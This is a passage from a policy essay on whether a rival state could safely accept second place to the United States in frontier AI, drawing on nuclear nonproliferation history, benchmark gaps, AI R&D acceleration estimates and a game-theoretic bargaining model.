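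India's purchases of foreign chips are consistent with its refusal to sign the NPT. In the 1960s it bought foreign reactors while refusing to promise never to build a bomb, and it now buys foreign chips without promising anything about its own models. Saudi Arabia likewise spent years resisting an American request to renounce enrichment, which the UAE had agreed to do in 2009, but the rules on its chips do not require it to renounce a technology.

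All five states may also be buying American AI because they have little choice. The economist Clemens Fuest, quoted by DW, put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at less than 5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. France could build its own missiles in the 1960s, at great expense, but it cannot now produce the most advanced AI chips. Its purchases are therefore weak evidence that it has become more willing to depend on Washington. Britain's purchases may likewise have less to do with its history of buying American missiles than with its lack of a company like Nvidia.

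## Why second place in AI may cost more than giving up nuclear weapons

Britain, France, India and the Gulf states buy American AI without promising to stop competing with it. A rival that accepted permanent second place would have to make that promise. States that made a similar promise about nuclear weapons, such as Japan and West Germany, often prospered afterwards. But several arguments suggest that a country would do worse without frontier AI, and some have much better evidence than others.

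### One technology for growth, science and war

Giving up nuclear weapons saves a government money, but as Goldstein and Salib argue, giving up advanced AI would mean losing medical and economic benefits. The same AI model can write software, help design a drug, sort through intelligence reports and look for weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. A country therefore cannot easily give up the military uses and keep the civilian ones.

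Investors expect AI to matter this much. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing eightfold a year.

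These figures reflect hopes and sales more than benefits to a country. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites estimates that four large American companies will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. To earn a 10 per cent return on the higher sum, they would need about $2.7 trillion in revenue a year, which he calls ambitious. But a rival has to decide whether to accept second place before anyone knows if the investment will pay off. Ferguson also quotes Bessent as saying, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." A government whose officials talk this way would find it hard to persuade Beijing that second place is comfortable.

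### How far behind is safe

A small nuclear force like China's can deter a much larger one, because even a few warheads could destroy several cities. AI has no obvious equivalent of a small but sufficient arsenal, since a model that is nearly as good as the enemy's may still fail at the tasks that matter most.

Tests of hacking ability illustrate the problem. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) placed in the top tier of the world's models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers then tried it on 41 software flaws. The strongest American models became able to run any code they chose on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of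 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

A lead in the laboratory takes time to reach the armed forces, though. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin says that approving a model for classified American military work can take more than a year. He cites reports that the planners of the 2026 attack on Iran used a model that was 20 months old. If armies use models that old, a rival seven months behind at the frontier could still give its forces equally good models.

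This would help a state much less if it had accepted second place. Today's gap of several months separates two countries that are both trying to build the best models. A country that promised to stop would fall another year behind every year, unless the leader kept supplying it with newer technology.

### Whether a lead compounds

A lead could also grow by itself if better AI sped up the leader's AI research. The best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. After examining research at Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

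The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away.

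Work other than coding may still hold research back. In a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, one contributor gave the example of a team that spends half its time on coding and half on everything else. If neither can replace the other, even instantaneous coding by AI would at most double the team's output. Another contributor thought that faster coding mainly let people test more ideas and did not raise the proportion of good ones.

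Faster research can widen the leader's advantage in capability even if its lead in time stays the same. If China goes through the same acceleration seven months later, it stays seven months behind, but the leader can accomplish more in those months. The research group Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of AI capability had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a seven-month lead equals about 8 points, roughly the gap Epoch AI finds between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At twice the pace, it would equal about 16. Some economic models cited in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months, and a seven-month lead could then be decisive.

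So far, the gap between the two countries has not clearly widened:

- Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.
- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre, rates a Chinese model of June 2026 about equal to an American one released six months earlier. In April CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.
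- Graylin puts the gap at only two or three months.
- On 35 tests that Moonshot published itself, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

Percentage gaps are less useful. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of about 3 per cent the lowest on record, although Stanford's index had already reported 2.7 per cent in April. A gap of a few points in average scores can hide a large gap on the hardest tasks, as it did with hacking.

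These comparisons mostly cover public models, and the leading companies also have unreleased ones. The comparisons suggest that the American lead is not already growing quickly, but the gap could be wider among unreleased models, or it could change suddenly once AI does most of the research.

### When the supplier changes its mind

A country that depends on foreign nuclear technology can often store some of it, such as reactor fuel or missiles, but a customer can't store an AI model that runs on the supplier's computers, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026.

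The supplier can also weaken the service without ending it. The American models that CAISI tested have safeguards that block certain requests, which the testers had switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. Such safeguards have good uses, but a supplier could use the same method to keep a junior state from doing military or scientific work. The supplier could also make the answers slightly worse, and the junior state might not notice.

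Chinese developers felt the effects of lost access in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai had missed the planned date for its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing the distillation of their models. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* likewise describes a clampdown by Washington and the American laboratories.

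Washington had not promised the Chinese companies this access, so restricting it did not break a bargain. The companies also kept working. That same week Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three to four times its size. A country that had closed its own laboratories under a treaty could not have responded this way.

A country is safer with a downloaded copy of a model than with access over the internet, because the supplier cannot take the copy back. But the copy becomes outdated, and the country still needs chips to run it.

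### Inspectors in ordinary industry

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium, plutonium and the plants that handle them. But the chips that train a frontier model can also run a bank's customer service or a hospital's records, so inspectors looking for secret training might need access to data centres that serve the whole economy. The Chinese government would have more reason to fear for its industrial secrets than West Germany did in the 1960s, especially if Americans joined the inspections.

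METR's review at Anthropic gives some idea of the difficulty. Anthropic invited the review but removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR saw that evidence but did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems. A treaty between rivals would require each to show sensitive material to people it trusted much less than Anthropic trusted METR.

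The two governments could make inspections less intrusive by limiting them to the largest data centres, since training frontier models takes enormous computing power. But they would have to keep lowering the threshold as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power, which is happening quickly if Z.ai's description of GLM-5.4 is accurate.

### Returning to the race

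A state that gives up nuclear weapons can rebuild them later without matching its rivals' latest designs, because a bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city. North Korea first tested one in 2006, more than sixty years after the United States, and still gained a deterrent. A state that gave up frontier AI for ten years would have to catch up with whatever the leader had built in the meantime.

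A country that stopped training the largest AI models might also lose the people it would need to start again. Engineers learn to train very large models partly by training them, and ambitious researchers might emigrate if they could not work on the best models at home. China would start with a great deal of talent. Graylin says that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there and that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of AI papers. Researchers in China could keep some of their skills by working on smaller models. No leading AI country has ever stopped and tried to return, so nobody knows how quickly the skills would fade.

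### The worked example without a fallback

These arguments all suggest that a junior state could do less about a broken promise in AI than in a nuclear bargain. In the earlier example, the junior state could refuse the deal and enforce 30 a period, worth 300 in total. The leader offered it 45 a period, worth 450 if the leader always kept its promise. If the leader broke its promise, the junior state could still enforce 20 a period.

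Suppose that a junior that has accepted second place in AI can enforce nothing. A broken deal is then worth only the single payment of 45, instead of 225. If q is the probability that the leader keeps its promise for good, the junior should accept if

450q + 45(1 − q) ≥ 300

This requires q to be at least 255/405, or about 0.63, compared with one third in the nuclear version. The table also includes an intermediate case and a larger payment.

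| What the junior can enforce after a breach | Trust needed if the leader offers 45 | Trust needed if the leader offers 60 | Payments of 45 needed if a breach is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 a period | 0.33 | 0.17 | 5 |
| 10 a period | 0.52 | 0.33 | 9 |
| Nothing | 0.63 | 0.44 | 11 |

Money makes up for a lack of trust less well when the junior has no fallback. Raising the payment from 45 to 60 halves the trust required in the nuclear version but cuts it by less than a third in the AI version. Even if the leader offered the whole 100 each period, the junior would need to see at least a 0.22 chance that the payments would last.

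The last column matters because AI is changing fast. A junior that was sure of eventual betrayal would still sign if it expected enough payments first, but it would now need eleven instead of five. If each period is a year, few governments would be confident of receiving all eleven before the balance of power changed.

Small steps could still help. With no trust, the junior would want 300 at once to give up all 30 units, three times what the leader can offer in one period. If it gave up one unit at a time, payments falling from 39 to 10 over thirty steps would be enough. Concessions in AI may be harder to divide into small steps, because a country that pauses for a year cannot control how much the leader achieves in that year.

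Zero is an assumption, chosen to show what happens if the junior loses all its bargaining power. Most objections to the argument amount to the claim that the junior would keep some power, or that refusing would be worth less than 300.

### Shared benefits

The leader could cheaply give the junior copies of models that the junior would otherwise have to build, but the junior would also need chips to run them. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, estimates that American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. If both had the same model, the American companies could run about seven times as many copies.

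A country may not need the best model to grow rich. Graylin thinks China is gaining more by spreading "good enough" AI through its economy than the United States will gain by trying to build the most advanced models. ByteDance's chatbot has more than 100 million users a day, and he says recent Chinese models perform within a few per cent of the American ones at about a tenth of the price. If he is right, the economic cost of second place could be fairly small.

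That is probably the best reply to the claim about growth, but it doesn't answer the one about broken promises. Sharing finished products gives the junior partner more while the deal lasts, but only sharing knowledge, chips or copies of the models would leave it with something to rely on after the deal ends.

### Open models and imitation

The junior state might also catch up by using open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Graylin concludes that any advantage based on software is temporary.

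But China makes many of the best open models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model in the world when it appeared, and Kimi K3 then beat it at hacking. If China agreed to stop building frontier models, much of the competition that keeps open models close to the frontier would disappear. The November restrictions also make imitation harder. Open models are therefore a good reason to doubt that the United States could keep a long lead while China was still competing, but they would protect China much less if it had agreed to stop.

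### A decisive lead may never appear

Perhaps no country will get far enough ahead for second place to be dangerous. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks a lasting, dominant lead is unlikely because Chinese laboratories usually follow within months. Like Graylin, he points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. *The Myth of the AI Race* predicts that each country will lead in different parts of the field, with the United States ahead in the most advanced services and China in cheaper models, robots and factories.

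The nuclear precedent supports a different conclusion for a country considering second place. The American monopoly ended because the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and built a bomb. If it had stopped its programme, the monopoly would have lasted longer.

A government would have to take the risk seriously even if it thought a decisive lead unlikely. Suppose the junior sees a one-in-four chance that a breach would leave it with nothing, and otherwise expects to enforce 20. A broken deal is then worth 180 on average, and the trust required rises from 0.33 to 0.44. A leader that did not fear losing would also have less reason to offer a deal, as in Stafford and Trager's model.

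### What nuclear weapons would still protect

China would keep its nuclear weapons under any of the proposed AI bargains, so an American government that broke one would still have to fear retaliation. Graylin argues that even a successful AI-enabled attack on China's infrastructure would bring a swift response that would devastate both sides.

AI could weaken this protection by helping an attacker find mobile missiles and submarines, disrupt the orders to fire, or shoot down the warheads that survived. It would have to do these things almost perfectly. If a country had 300 warheads, an attack that stopped 95 per cent of them would still let 15 through, and one that stopped 99 per cent would let through three, each of which could destroy much of a city. Success at hacking an undefended test network is very weak evidence that AI could help stop nearly all of a country's warheads.

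The junior might still be afraid, because without advanced AI of its own it would struggle to judge what the leader's systems could do. Ferguson thinks Beijing's insecurity is rational and that Xi could reasonably suppose Washington might strike before China finishes its military buildup. He offers no evidence that Chinese leaders expect this.

Nuclear weapons protect a country against only a narrow range of threats. They can deter an invasion, but they could not force a supplier to restore access to an AI model or make up for slower economic growth. The Soviet Union collapsed despite having thousands of warheads. A nuclear-armed state in second place would probably keep some bargaining power, but less than a state with both nuclear weapons and competitive AI. If the second-place state could secure a payoff of 10 per period after the leader broke its promise, it would accept the deal only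 if it thought the leader was slightly more likely than not to keep that promise.

### If the rival expects to lose anyway

The worked example supports Amodei's hope that adversaries would accept terms once they saw that they could not win. Suppose the leader is about to win the race, so a junior that refuses can enforce 30 a period for only five more periods and nothing after that. Refusing is then worth about 123 instead of 300. The junior should accept the original offer if it sees at least about a one-in-five chance that the leader will keep its promise, even if a breach would leave it with nothing. If it trusted the leader completely, it would accept as little as 13 a period.

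A government in that position could attack instead. Goldstein and Salib warn that a country falling behind has a strong incentive to do so before its rival's lead becomes permanent. Ferguson thinks the obvious move for China would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Such an attack would be extremely dangerous for China too, so it might still prefer a poor deal, but the leading country could not count on a despairing rival to sign one.

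Chinese leaders also have little reason to think defeat is certain, since the measured gap is still several months. The November restrictions could change that if Chinese models start to fall further behind, but they could equally convince Beijing never to depend on American technology again.
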